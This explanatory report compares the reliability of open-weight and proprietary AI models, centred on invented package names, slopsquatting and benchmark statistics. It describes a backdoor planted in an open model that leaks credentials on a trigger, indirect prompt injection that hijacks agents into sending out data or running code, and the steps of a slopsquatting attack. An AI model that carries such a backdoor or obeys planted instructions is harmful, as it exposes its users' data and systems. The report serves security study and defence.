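# Reliability gaps between open-weight and proprietary AI models and the security risk they create downstream

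## What a reliability gap is and how a model's mistakes reach other people

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) examined 576,000 pieces of code written by 16 language models and checked whether the software packages the code called for existed. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open-source models did not exist.

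That difference is an example of a reliability gap, which is the difference in a specified error rate between two models, or two defined groups of models, on the same task. Reliability gaps matter for security because an organisation that builds on a model inherits the model's mistakes. These include insecure code, references to packages that do not exist, wrong commands to other programs and false statements, and they can harm people who never interacted with the model.

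The 2024 figures are averages over groups of models and are now dated. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five newer models on the same prompts, and the only open one, DeepSeek V3.2, scored within the range of the other four. Over the same period, many more organisations came to depend on open models. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that their share of traffic through one relay service, Vercel's AI Gateway, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. One gateway's customers are not the whole market, but the upward trend is fairly clear.

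### Open-weight and proprietary models

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it learns in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whether or not its training data and code are public. A proprietary model is one that outsiders can use only through its developer's service or hosts the developer has licensed. Studies also call such models closed or commercial.

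Many authors, including Spracklen and colleagues, write "open-source" where "open-weight" would be more exact. According to *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for corporate buyers by the law firm Cooley, open-source software generally comes under standard licences with broad rights, while open weights often come under custom terms that may limit commercial use, redistribution or further training.

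The deployer is the organisation that puts a model into a product or workflow and bears the first consequences of its errors. The choice between an open-weight and a proprietary model affects what the deployer can see, change, pin to a fixed version and switch off.

A deployer of a proprietary model sees its inputs, the model's outputs and whatever documentation the developer publishes. With open weights, a deployer can examine the model file and run the model on its own machines without sharing data with the developer. It may still know little about how the developer made the model, since open weights need not come with training data, source code or training methods. It can also have the file without knowing everything in it. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid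 a backdoor in a small open model, using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When run through OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI, the model disclosed a project's credentials once it encountered the backdoor's trigger. Joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, which Markovic summarises, therefore advises deployers to confirm by cryptographic signature that a file matches the original before they test the model's behaviour.

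Open weights also let a deployer alter the model. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, listed the main techniques in its 2024 report on open weights: fine-tuning (further training on new data), quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision), pruning (removing some of the weights) and merging several models into one. These typically take far less money and skill than training a new model, and a deployer can use them to correct an error that matters to its own work. But according to Microsoft and NVIDIA, fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without affecting its performance on tasks, so a modified model may pass an ordinary quality check and still be less safe than the original. With a proprietary model, the deployer can rewrite the instructions it gives the model and, where the vendor offers it, fine-tune through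 the vendor's service, but the vendor controls everything else.

To pin a model is to keep using one exact version, so that last month's test results still describe this month's behaviour. Some vendors of hosted models offer pinned versions, but NVIDIA's *Do you have to run your own model to freeze AI behavior?* points out that a pin lasts only while the vendor keeps that version available. NVIDIA has an interest in the answer, since it promotes its own open models, but the point is right, and it also applies to open models hosted by a vendor. On 21 October 2026, after three months' notice, Google Cloud retired its hosted copies of a batch of open models, including DeepSeek V3.2, the open model in Churilov's comparison. Google's notice pointed customers to a way to run the same weights themselves. Users of a proprietary model don't have that option when its developer retires it. DigitalOcean's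 *Model Support Policy*, which covers a cloud service that offers both open and proprietary models, warns that support periods for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models may follow those companies' own end-of-life schedules.

Any deployer can stop using a faulty model, but the developer of a proprietary model who discovers a dangerous fault can also withdraw the faulty version from all customers at once. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing open-weight models, stresses that developers cannot recall those models after release. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7b, which the French company Mistral AI released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. NTIA adds that legal takedown requests are more useful against large, heavily used models, which tend to run in commercial data centres, than against small models on private machines.

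### Reliability and misuse

Much of the public argument about open weights concerns misuse, where a user wants the model to help do harm. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that users can quickly and cheaply remove the safeguards that keep an open model from harmful behaviour. Reliability, by contrast, is how often a model does a legitimate task correctly and safely, including when outsiders tamper with the data it reads.

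The two differ in what the user wanted and who was harmed. Someone who asks for malware and gets it has what they wanted, and the victim is someone else. A programmer who asks for a login page and gets one that lets strangers in did not want that flaw, and the programmer's employer is among the victims.

Agent hijacking is harder to classify. An agent is a model that acts through other software, such as by reading email or running commands. In a hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in data that the agent will read, such as a web page or a code repository, and the agent follows them. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes typical results, in which the agent sends the user's sensitive data to the attacker or downloads and runs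 malicious code.

Hijacking counts as a failure of reliability rather than misuse because the attacker is not the user. The user may have asked only for a summary of the morning's email and lost private data as a result. The classification holds even when a hijacked agent harms third parties, for example by sending phishing messages from the user's account, because the user did not ask for that either. The weakness is common. In the competition that CAISI analysed, participants found at least one working attack against each of 13 leading models.

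Keeping the categories apart prevents the common mistake of judging the security of a model's code by its refusal scores. Removing a model's refusals makes it more useful to criminals but may not change how well it writes login pages, and a model that refuses every request for malware may still write a login page with a security hole.

### From error to harm

A mistake in a model's output harms no one until something passes it on. It reaches other people in five steps, which an imaginary online shop can illustrate.

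1. **The model errs.** A programmer at the shop asks a coding assistant for a function that checks a customer's name and password against a database. The model writes one that pastes whatever the customer types straight into the database command.
2. **The error enters a product.** The function works, and the programmer adds it to the shop's website.
3. **Checks miss it.** The shop's tests try a correct password and a wrong one, and the function handles both properly. Nobody tries a name that contains database code.
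4. **An attacker finds or provokes it.** A stranger types a fragment of database code into the name field. The database runs it as part of the command, the password check drops out, and the stranger is in.
5. **Someone is harmed.** The intruder copies the customers' addresses and order histories. The shop has to answer for the breach, and its customers bear the loss of privacy.

Programmers know this flaw as SQL injection, and it is much older than language models.

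A benchmark error rate covers only the first step, in which the model makes a mistake. A team that scans all new code for known flaws may end up safer with a worse model than a careless team with a better one. An estimate of the risk therefore also needs numbers for the later steps.

The steps do not always come in this order. In the attack using invented packages that Churilov describes, the attacker first questions a model to learn which package names it tends to make up, then publishes malicious packages under those names, which anyone with an email address can do. Later, a developer asks a model for code, the model produces one of the names, and the developer's tools fetch the attacker's package and run it. In hijacking, the attacker acts first, because the planted instructions cause the model's error.

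The third step deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Spracklen and colleagues point out that checking whether a package exists does not protect against invented names once an attacker has registered them, because the packages then exist. They also cite earlier research in which programmers with AI help wrote less secure code and gained a false sense of security. If that holds in a given team, its programmers will check a model's work less carefully than a human colleague's.

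### The parties along the path

Four parties matter for most purposes. The model developer trains the model. The hosting provider runs it on its computers and answers requests. The deployer builds it into a product or workflow. The end user works with the result or, like the shop's customers, depends on it. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) describes a longer chain for open models, which separately lists suppliers of data and computing power, firms that adapt a model, and app stores and other distributors.

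The developer of a proprietary model often hosts it too, and any other host works under the developer's licence. Other organisations often host open-weight models, and they may have no contract with the developer.

The code editor Cursor is an example. In March 2026 it launched a coding model, Composer 2, built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to a Moonshot post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Cursor accessed Kimi through a third company, Fireworks AI, under a commercial agreement. Moonshot had trained the base model, Fireworks hosted it, and Cursor trained it further and put it into a product. Cursor's customers did not learn this from the launch. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reports that the company confirmed the model's origin only after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation.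 A Cursor executive said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing effort, so Composer 2 may well make different mistakes from Kimi K2.5. A customer who did not know about Kimi would not have thought to compare them.

Dividing these roles also makes faults harder to fix. The developer of an open model can publish corrected weights, but each host and self-hosting deployer decides whether to install them. Hosts also choose their own software and numerical precision, so the same model can behave differently on different hosts. Services such as OpenRouter, which offers hundreds of models from dozens of providers through a single interface, add another company between the deployer and the host.

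A deployer that runs the weights itself takes on the work of a hosting provider, which Cooley lists as access controls, monitoring, content safeguards, maintenance and fixing vulnerabilities. It may also have no provider to compensate it for harmful or inaccurate output. Hiring a company to host the model can provide some contractual protection and established security controls, but it adds another supplier to vet. Microsoft and NVIDIA hold that a system's risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it, not just on whether the weights are open. That seems right, but a deployer of open weights more often has to supply the safeguards itself.

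### Buying a model and releasing one

Two groups use evidence about reliability gaps to make different decisions. A deployer choosing a model wants to know how many errors each candidate will introduce into its product, given the deployer's tasks and the host that will serve the model. It also wants to know what to require of the supplier. If it chooses badly, it can limit the harm by adding checks or, at some cost, switching to another model.

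Nobody can fully reverse a developer's decision to publish a model's weights or a government's decision to allow it. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies signed a letter in support of open-weight AI. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined within days and Anthropic did not. NTIA's test for release decisions is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what available alternatives already allow. The agency cautions that releasing an unsafe model is not wise merely because equally unsafe ones are already in circulation.

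For reliability, the test depends on what people would otherwise use. An open model that writes insecure code more often than the best proprietary model adds risk if it draws users away from that model. If its users would otherwise have run an older, worse open model, the release may reduce the number of flaws that reach the public.

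## Choosing which models to compare and how many tests to run

The size of a reliability gap depends on which open-weight and proprietary models the tester compares. Testers commonly choose them in one of four ways, each suited to a different question.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The average of several open models against the average of several proprietary ones | How did the two groups in this study do? |
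| Two models with the same release date | What does a user give up today by choosing the open one? |
| Two models of equal general ability | Do open models make more mistakes for some reason other than being less capable? |
| The two models a buyer can afford | Which one will put fewer errors into this product? |

How far the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro trails proprietary models depends on which one it is compared with. It came out in April 2026, a day after OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so a comparison by release date pairs those two. CAISI (2026) found GPT-5.5 far ahead. On PortBench, which tests rewriting a program in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44%. But GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored only 41%. On CAISI's scale of general ability, GPT-5.4 mini got 749 points to DeepSeek's 800, a difference roughly within the margins of error.

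CAISI also used GPT-5.4 mini to compare costs, after ruling out US models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (the unit of text that vendors charge for). DeepSeek's list price for fresh input was more than twice that of GPT-5.4 mini, yet its model cost less per solved task on five of seven benchmarks. Cost per finished task is therefore a better basis for a buyer's comparison than cost per token.

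### How class averages mislead

In an invented example, a tester compares eight open models with one proprietary model that makes errors in 5% of tests. Two of the open models are large and also make errors in 5% of tests. The other six are small and make errors in 27%. The open models' average error rate is (2 × 5 + 6 × 27) ÷ 8 = 21.5%, about four times the proprietary model's. But a buyer choosing between the proprietary model and either of the large open ones would find no difference in error rate.

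This is a composition effect, because the average depends on which models are in the group and can change a lot even if no model does. If the tester drops three of the small models, the open average falls to 18.2%. If the tester weights the models by use, and 90% of requests go to the two large ones, it falls to 7.2%.

Small models are still worth testing because many people run them. But they are best compared with small proprietary models, since comparing them with a flagship partly measures the effect of size. The 2024 averages for invented package names may have the same problem, and only the rates for each model can show how much of the gap between open and commercial models comes from the mix of models in each group.

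### How far open models trail in general ability

To compare models of equal ability, a tester has to know which proprietary model an open one matches. Researchers usually express the answer as a lag, the time between the open model and the first proprietary model that scored at least as well.

The best open-weight model is about three months behind proprietary models, according to the newest measurement. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka used the Progress Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale.

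Government testers have found longer lags. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 and probably the most capable open model at the time, had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. Two months earlier, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, level with GPT-5.

CAISI's method comes from school testing, where examiners estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together. Each model gets an ability score θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI rescales the scores so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, so under this formula it has about a 93% chance of solving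 a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

Some of the spread between three and eight months comes from testing different models on different dates, and a good deal of it comes from differences in method.

The choice of tests matters most. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro was level with models about two months old. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks without regard to the results and included some that are not public. The estimates for GLM-5.2 differed less. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker built on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, matched it with GPT-5.4 and put it 3.4 months behind, while CAISI put it six months behind.

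The measured lag between open and proprietary models depends on how "caught up" is defined. The research group Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into one index and found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026. It counted an open model as caught up unless the proprietary one was significantly better, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. The lag rose to six months when it required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher.

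The measured lag also depends on the day of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, because a lag grows every day until the next open release. It is also hard to predict when open models will catch up. Dborin predicted a date in the title of *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, but Raschka measured a lag of three months on that day.

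The lag also varies by type of work. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking tasks but almost seven months behind on simulated multi-step attacks. The institute treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it had fewer of those simulations. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar lag for the newer GLM-5.3.

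A reasonable estimate is that the leading open-weight models in late 2026 are three to six months behind proprietary ones in ability, with the longer end more likely on unfamiliar or lengthy work. This lag helps a tester choose a proprietary model to compare with an open-weight one, such as Claude Fable 5.1 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. To measure the reliability gap, the tester still needs to count both models' mistakes.

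### How many tests are enough

Suppose a model writes insecure code in 25 of 500 tests. The measured rate is 5%, but another 500 tests would probably give a slightly different number. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty and is roughly p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) for a rate p measured over n tests. Here it runs from 3.1% to 6.9%, so another model with a measured rate of 4% over 500 tests might be better, equal or worse.

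The number of tests should therefore follow from the smallest difference that would change the decision. Testers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). With those settings, the number of trials for each model is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

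To tell 4% from 5%, the bracket is 0.0384 + 0.0475 = 0.0859 and the divisor is 0.01² = 0.0001, so n is about 6,700. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for comparing model evaluations that offers this kind of calculation, and a simulation for when the approximation fails.

| True error rates | Independent trials per model |
|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | about 70 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 4% and 5% | about 6,700 |
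| 4.5% and 5% | about 28,000 |

Large gaps take few tests to find, though the formula is only approximate for them. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of tests needed. A buyer with 300 test prompts can detect a model that is much worse, but is unlikely to be able to rank two good ones.

The table assumes independent trials, but ten answers to the same prompt are not independent, because a model that gets a prompt wrong once will often get it wrong again. If a test collects n answers, with m answers per prompt and a correlation of ρ between answers to the same prompt, they are equivalent to only n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent trials. For example, if ρ is 0.5, running 670 prompts ten times each produces 6,700 answers but is equivalent to about 1,200 independent trials. Even unlimited repeats of those prompts would never be equivalent to more than 1,340, so the tester would do better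 to write new prompts.

Real benchmarks can lose far more than that. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and answers within a rule correlate at about 0.9. That cuts the effective number of questions roughly forty-fold, to about 130, and three leading models that scored within a point of each other were not statistically separable. The effect is mild in other cases. When *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, accounted for the grouping of its 1,200 comparisons into 200 sets, the confidence intervals grew by 11–27% and the ranking did not change.

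Testers who repeat prompts also need to decide what they want to estimate. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance from CAISI's parent agency, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. A difference between two models may be statistically significant on the fixed set but not for the larger population. Deployers nearly always care about the larger population, because their users won't type in the benchmark's prompts, so they need the wider confidence interval that comes with estimating accuracy on it.

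Giving both models the same prompts keeps either from scoring higher because its prompts were easier, and the analysis should compare the results prompt by prompt. Comparing more than two models produces more false differences by chance. Six models make 15 pairs, and a 5% false-alarm rate on each pair yields 0.75 false differences on average if all six are equally good. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, tested six open models on 1,497 shared questions and found that claims about which models were better held up only after accounting for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons.

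### Refusals and leaked questions

Running more tests reduces random error but not bias in the count. Refusals are a common source of bias, because a program that a model declines to write can't be counted as insecure.

In another invented example, model A answers all 1,000 requests and writes 50 insecure programs, a rate of 5%. Model B refuses 300 requests and writes 42 insecure programs among the other 700. B's rate is 4.2% of all requests, which makes it look safer than A, but 6% of the programs it wrote. Even 6% may be too low if B refused the hardest requests. The fairest approach is to compare the two models on the requests that both answered and report the refusal rates with the result. Refusing a legitimate request is also a failure, though less dangerous than a security hole.

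Testers handle refusals differently depending on their purpose. In its capability tests, CAISI used versions of GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models with the vendors' external safeguards switched off, to reduce refusals and measure the most the models could do. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some hacking tasks, UK AISI tried again. Both choices make sense for measuring capability, but a buyer will get the public version with its safeguards on and should test that.

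The other bias to look for is contamination, which occurs when test questions, or close copies, end up in a model's training data, so that the model has partly memorized the answers. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than proprietary models on private benchmarks, plausibly because developers of open models tune harder for public ones. If so, public tests understate the gap.

A large gap on a private test is a reason to suspect contamination, but it doesn't prove it. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by only 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software bugs, but by 36 points on the non-public PortBench. Yet the proprietary GPT-5.4 mini scored almost the same as GLM-5.2 on both tests, with 73% against 75% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% against 42% on PortBench. PortBench may simply be better at separating strong models from middling ones.

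Unpublished questions are the best protection against models having already seen the test, and a deployer can write them from its own past work. They don't stay secret for long if the tester sends them to outside services, which is why one question set in ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, is called "semi-private". NIST has started to offer a public alternative, which PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes as independent tests on blind datasets.

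### What a published comparison must state

CAISI has drafted general guidance for benchmark testers, which it introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft asks for confidence intervals or standard errors, and for claims that stay within what the benchmark covers. It also treats internet access during a test as a contamination risk. A comparison of open and proprietary models needs a few more details. It should state:

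- the exact version and release date of each model, the date of the test, and why the tester chose these models
- a separate result for every model, next to any group average
- who hosted each model, at what numerical precision and with which settings and safeguards, since hosts can differ
- what counted as an error, and how many refusals, empty answers and broken outputs there were
- the number of distinct tasks and the number of answers per task
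- a confidence interval for the difference between models that allows for repeated tasks, and the total number of comparisons made
- where the tasks came from, and whether they were public before the models' training ended
- for agents, the surrounding software, the tools and the test environment, which Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists among the extra complications of testing them

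## Invented software package names

Package names are among the easier model outputs to check because a tester can look them up. Researchers call a reference to a nonexistent package a package hallucination. They gave the same prompts to one set of models in 2024 and another in 2026, which allows a comparison of the reliability gap in those two years.

### How an invented name becomes an attack

Most programs rely on packages of code that other people have published. Python programmers get them from a registry called PyPI and JavaScript programmers from one called npm, usually with a one-line install command. A language model writes such a command one token at a time, choosing each token largely by its probability given the text so far. Unless someone has connected the model to the registry, it doesn't check whether the package exists. The model has learned many real names and the patterns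 they follow, and an invented name that fits those patterns can be more probable than any real one.

Some errors have a traceable source. For example, Python programmers install the image library as Pillow but load it in code as PIL. Churilov suspects that different models learn the same wrong package names from tutorials that use informal names like this. Spracklen and colleagues found that 8.7% of the nonexistent Python packages in their 2024 data were real JavaScript packages, while only 0.17% were packages that had disappeared from PyPI. Few of the names looked like typing errors, since only 13.4% were within two characters of a real package name and almost half were six or more characters away.

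Slopsquatting is the practice of registering a malicious package under a name that an AI model has invented and waiting for someone to install it. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the word. The attacker needs no access to the developer's machine or the model vendor's systems, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads. Churilov surveyed five models for about $1,160 in model fees, so searching for invented names is cheap.

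A programmer typing an install command might notice an odd package name, but a coding agent may just run it. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) reports that the production coding agents it tested follow installation instructions in project documentation without questioning package names, sources or versions.

### The 2024 measurements

Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models in Python and 14 of them in JavaScript, with about 19,200 prompts per test. Half the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. The rest were coding tasks that a model wrote from descriptions of popular packages.

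The researchers took package names from install commands in the answers, asked each model which packages its code needed, and asked which packages would help with the original task. They then compared the names with complete lists from PyPI and npm. The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of those mentions were of packages that did not exist, comprising 205,474 distinct names.

| Model | Type | Python | JavaScript |
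|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Proprietary | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4 | Proprietary | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Proprietary | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek 1B | Open | 13.6% | 27.5% |
| WizardCoder 33B | Open | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| DeepSeek 33B | Open | 16.5% | 17.1% |
| MagiCoder 7B | Open | 16.6% | 29.9% |
| DeepSeek 6B | Open | 16.6% | 24.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Open | 16.8% | 21.2% |
| CodeLlama 13B | Open | 18.0% | 28.6% |
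| OpenChat 7B | Open | 18.3% | 23.0% |
| WizardCoder 7B Python | Open | 20.7% | – |
| Mistral 7B | Open | 20.7% | 24.8% |
| CodeLlama 34B Python | Open | 21.0% | – |
| CodeLlama 34B | Open | 21.2% | 34.6% |
| CodeLlama 7B | Open | 26.1% | 35.7% |

The 21.7% average for open models is the unweighted mean of their 24 results in this table. Meta's CodeLlama models raised it the most, but without them it would still be 19.8%, so the mix of open models explains little of the gap between open and proprietary models. The lowest open result, 13.6%, was well above the highest proprietary one, 8.7%.

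The two groups differed in more than their licences. All three proprietary models came from OpenAI and were among the strongest of their time, while nearly all the open ones had between 1 and 34 billion parameters. The researchers also ran every open model in quantized form, which they expected to have little effect on accuracy and to match what ordinary users would run. Many developers in 2024 had the same choice between OpenAI's best models and open models that fitted on modest hardware, but the study cannot show how a large open model at full precision would have performed.

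An attacker benefits most from names that come up repeatedly, so the researchers reran 500 Python prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Many invented names are therefore predictable for a given model. They are less predictable across models, since 81% of the distinct names each came from only one of the 16 models.

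The rate of invented package names also rose with temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. For OpenAI's models, the rate rose slightly up to a temperature of 1 and steeply above it. At their highest temperature settings, the open models named more nonexistent packages than real ones.

### The 2026 replication

In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all the earlier figures. For this version, Churilov checked names against the live registries in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, using two lookup methods for each registry. A name counted as invented only if no package had that name when the model produced it.

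| Model | Invented, per package mention | Answers with an invented name | Refused or unusable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open) | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

DeepSeek V3.2's rate of invented names per mention is statistically indistinguishable from those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. It is significantly higher than those of the two Claude models, by 0.7 and 1.2 percentage points, but these differences are small compared with the fourfold gap in 2024.

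The gap seems to have closed because an open model improved, since the proprietary models' rates are about the same as before. All five models' rates fall between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the 5.2% average for proprietary models in 2024. The comparison between years is rough, though, because the 3.59% is for Python alone, and the best Python rate in 2026 was Claude Haiku 4.5's 4.38%. Churilov also took names only from install commands and import statements, while the 2024 researchers asked the models for lists of packages as well.

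#### Why the corrected rates fell

Earlier versions of the paper put the rates between 4.62% and 6.10%, and the corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Churilov's largest error was counting some valid import names as nonexistent packages. Import names such as PIL often differ from the name of the package that provides them. The new version still checks such a name against the registry if the model also used it in an install command, because that command would fetch whatever someone had registered under that exact name.

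Churilov removed 280 mentions from DeepSeek V3.2's count of invented package names, reducing it from 1,531 to 1,251. Of these, 164 were import names of real packages, 63 referred to packages that already existed but were missing from the older lists, and 36 were strings that no registry would accept as a name. Most of the rest were names whose status remained unclear after the checks.

#### Why the two rates rank the models differently

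The rate per mention is the share of package references that are invented. The rate per generation is the share of all answers, including refusals, that contain at least one invented name. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention and the lowest per generation because it refused or gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Those answers contain no package names, so they don't affect the rate per mention, but they lower the rate per generation because they still count as answers.

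For a buyer who needs working code, the relevant rate is the share of usable answers that contain an invented package name. Removing refusals from the denominator raises GPT-5.4-mini's rate from 2.15% to about 3.1%. DeepSeek V3.2's rate becomes about 2.7%, lower than that of every proprietary model except Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures are approximate because the refused prompts may differ from the rest.

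The type of work mattered more than the choice of model. For all five models, invented names made up a larger share of package mentions in Python than in JavaScript, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points, whereas the best and worst models were only 1.4 points apart overall. A deployer whose programmers mostly write Python should therefore expect more invented names than the overall rates suggest. The 2024 models had done worse in JavaScript. Prompts that a model had written from package descriptions led to invented names about twice as often as real questions from Stack Overflow did.

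#### Limits of the replication

The result is based on one open-weight model, and it is not certain which one. DeepSeek's service accepts requests under a general alias that does not fix a version. The alias nominally pointed to V3.2 during the test, but response data from the same period carried the identifier of the newer V4 Flash, so some of the answers may have come from that model.

Churilov did not test small, fine-tuned or quantized models, or agents that can search for packages. None of the five models came out after March 2026, so the results do not cover newer open models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The prompts have been public since January 2025 and may be in the models' training data, which would make all the rates look too low.

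### Shared names and registrations

All five models had 104 invented names in common, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. More than half of these are one character away from a real package's name. One malicious package under a shared name could reach users of several vendors, so the overlap also matters for estimates of total risk. The two models with the most invented names in common were the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 and the proprietary GPT-5.4-mini, which shared 344 of the 1,005 distinct names that either produced.

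Attackers could register only some of the shared names. For instance, an organisation owns the namespace that contains four of the npm names, and PyPI prohibits certain names. In April 2026, Churilov sent an earlier, longer list to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket, whose reviews left 53 names that an outsider could register. There is no new estimate of this number for the corrected list.

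Of the 2,282 distinct package names that the models invented, only 25 (1.1%) had been registered about six months later. One of these packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Another was an empty placeholder that its publisher described as a name reservation, and a third contained no code. Churilov did not inspect the files in the other 22. Researchers and defenders also reserve names, so 1.1% is not the rate of attacks.

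Churilov's list of shared names was public by mistake from 30 April to 7 November 2026, which provided a test of whether publishing invented names attracts attackers. In that time someone registered 1 of the 104 shared names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% of each group. The test was small and could reliably have detected only an increase from 1% to about 10% or more.

At least 23 of the package names that the models suggested had once hosted malware, which the registries later removed. Together, the figures suggest a real weakness that attackers have so far made little use of, at least under the names that these five models produced.

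### Small and compressed open models

The 2024 gap may well persist among smaller models. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, tested eight open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters in four programming languages. When the models were asked to list useful packages, the share that did not exist ranged from 16.1% for Mistral 7B to 47.9% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Size mattered a good deal, with Google's Gemma 3 having a rate of 38.2% with 1 billion parameters and 18.4% with 4 billion. The study included no proprietary models and used different prompts from Churilov's, so its rates do not measure a gap between open and proprietary models.

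Djire and colleagues also found that testers can overstate the problem by looking names up only on PyPI. Python's standard-library modules come with the language and are not listed there, so the lookup marks them as invented. Correcting for this lowered the models' combined Python rate from 32.3% to 24.7%. Some of the 2024 Python rates may be too high for the same reason, although Churilov found no standard-library names among the candidates in the replication.

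The measured rate for a single model can vary considerably with the test method. DeepSeek's 6.7-billion-parameter coding model invented 16.6% of the Python packages it named in the 2024 study and 12.6% in the test by Djire and colleagues. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured 8.4% in *PackMonitor*, using prompts from an automated testing tool. A difference of several points between models tested in separate studies is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

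Quantization can increase the rate at which models invent package names. Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Secure or Suspect?*, compared five sizes of Qwen model at full precision, 8 bits and 4 bits, asking for commands to install Go packages. For four of the five sizes, the 8-bit versions stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of the originals. The 4-bit versions were often much worse. On one set of prompts, the smallest model's rate rose from 54% to 99%, though on another the 7-billion-parameter model's rate fell from 34% to 10%. The researchers counted a package as real if its web address responded, which can misclassify some real packages. Deployers should still test the compressed version they plan to run.

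### Preventing invented names

Spracklen and colleagues tried three remedies on two of their open models:

- **Retrieval:** software searches a database of real packages and adds the five closest matches to the prompt.
- **Self-refinement:** software asks the model whether the packages it named are valid and, if the model answers no, requests a new answer, up to five times.
- **Fine-tuning:** the researchers trained the models further on earlier answers, after removing those with invented names.

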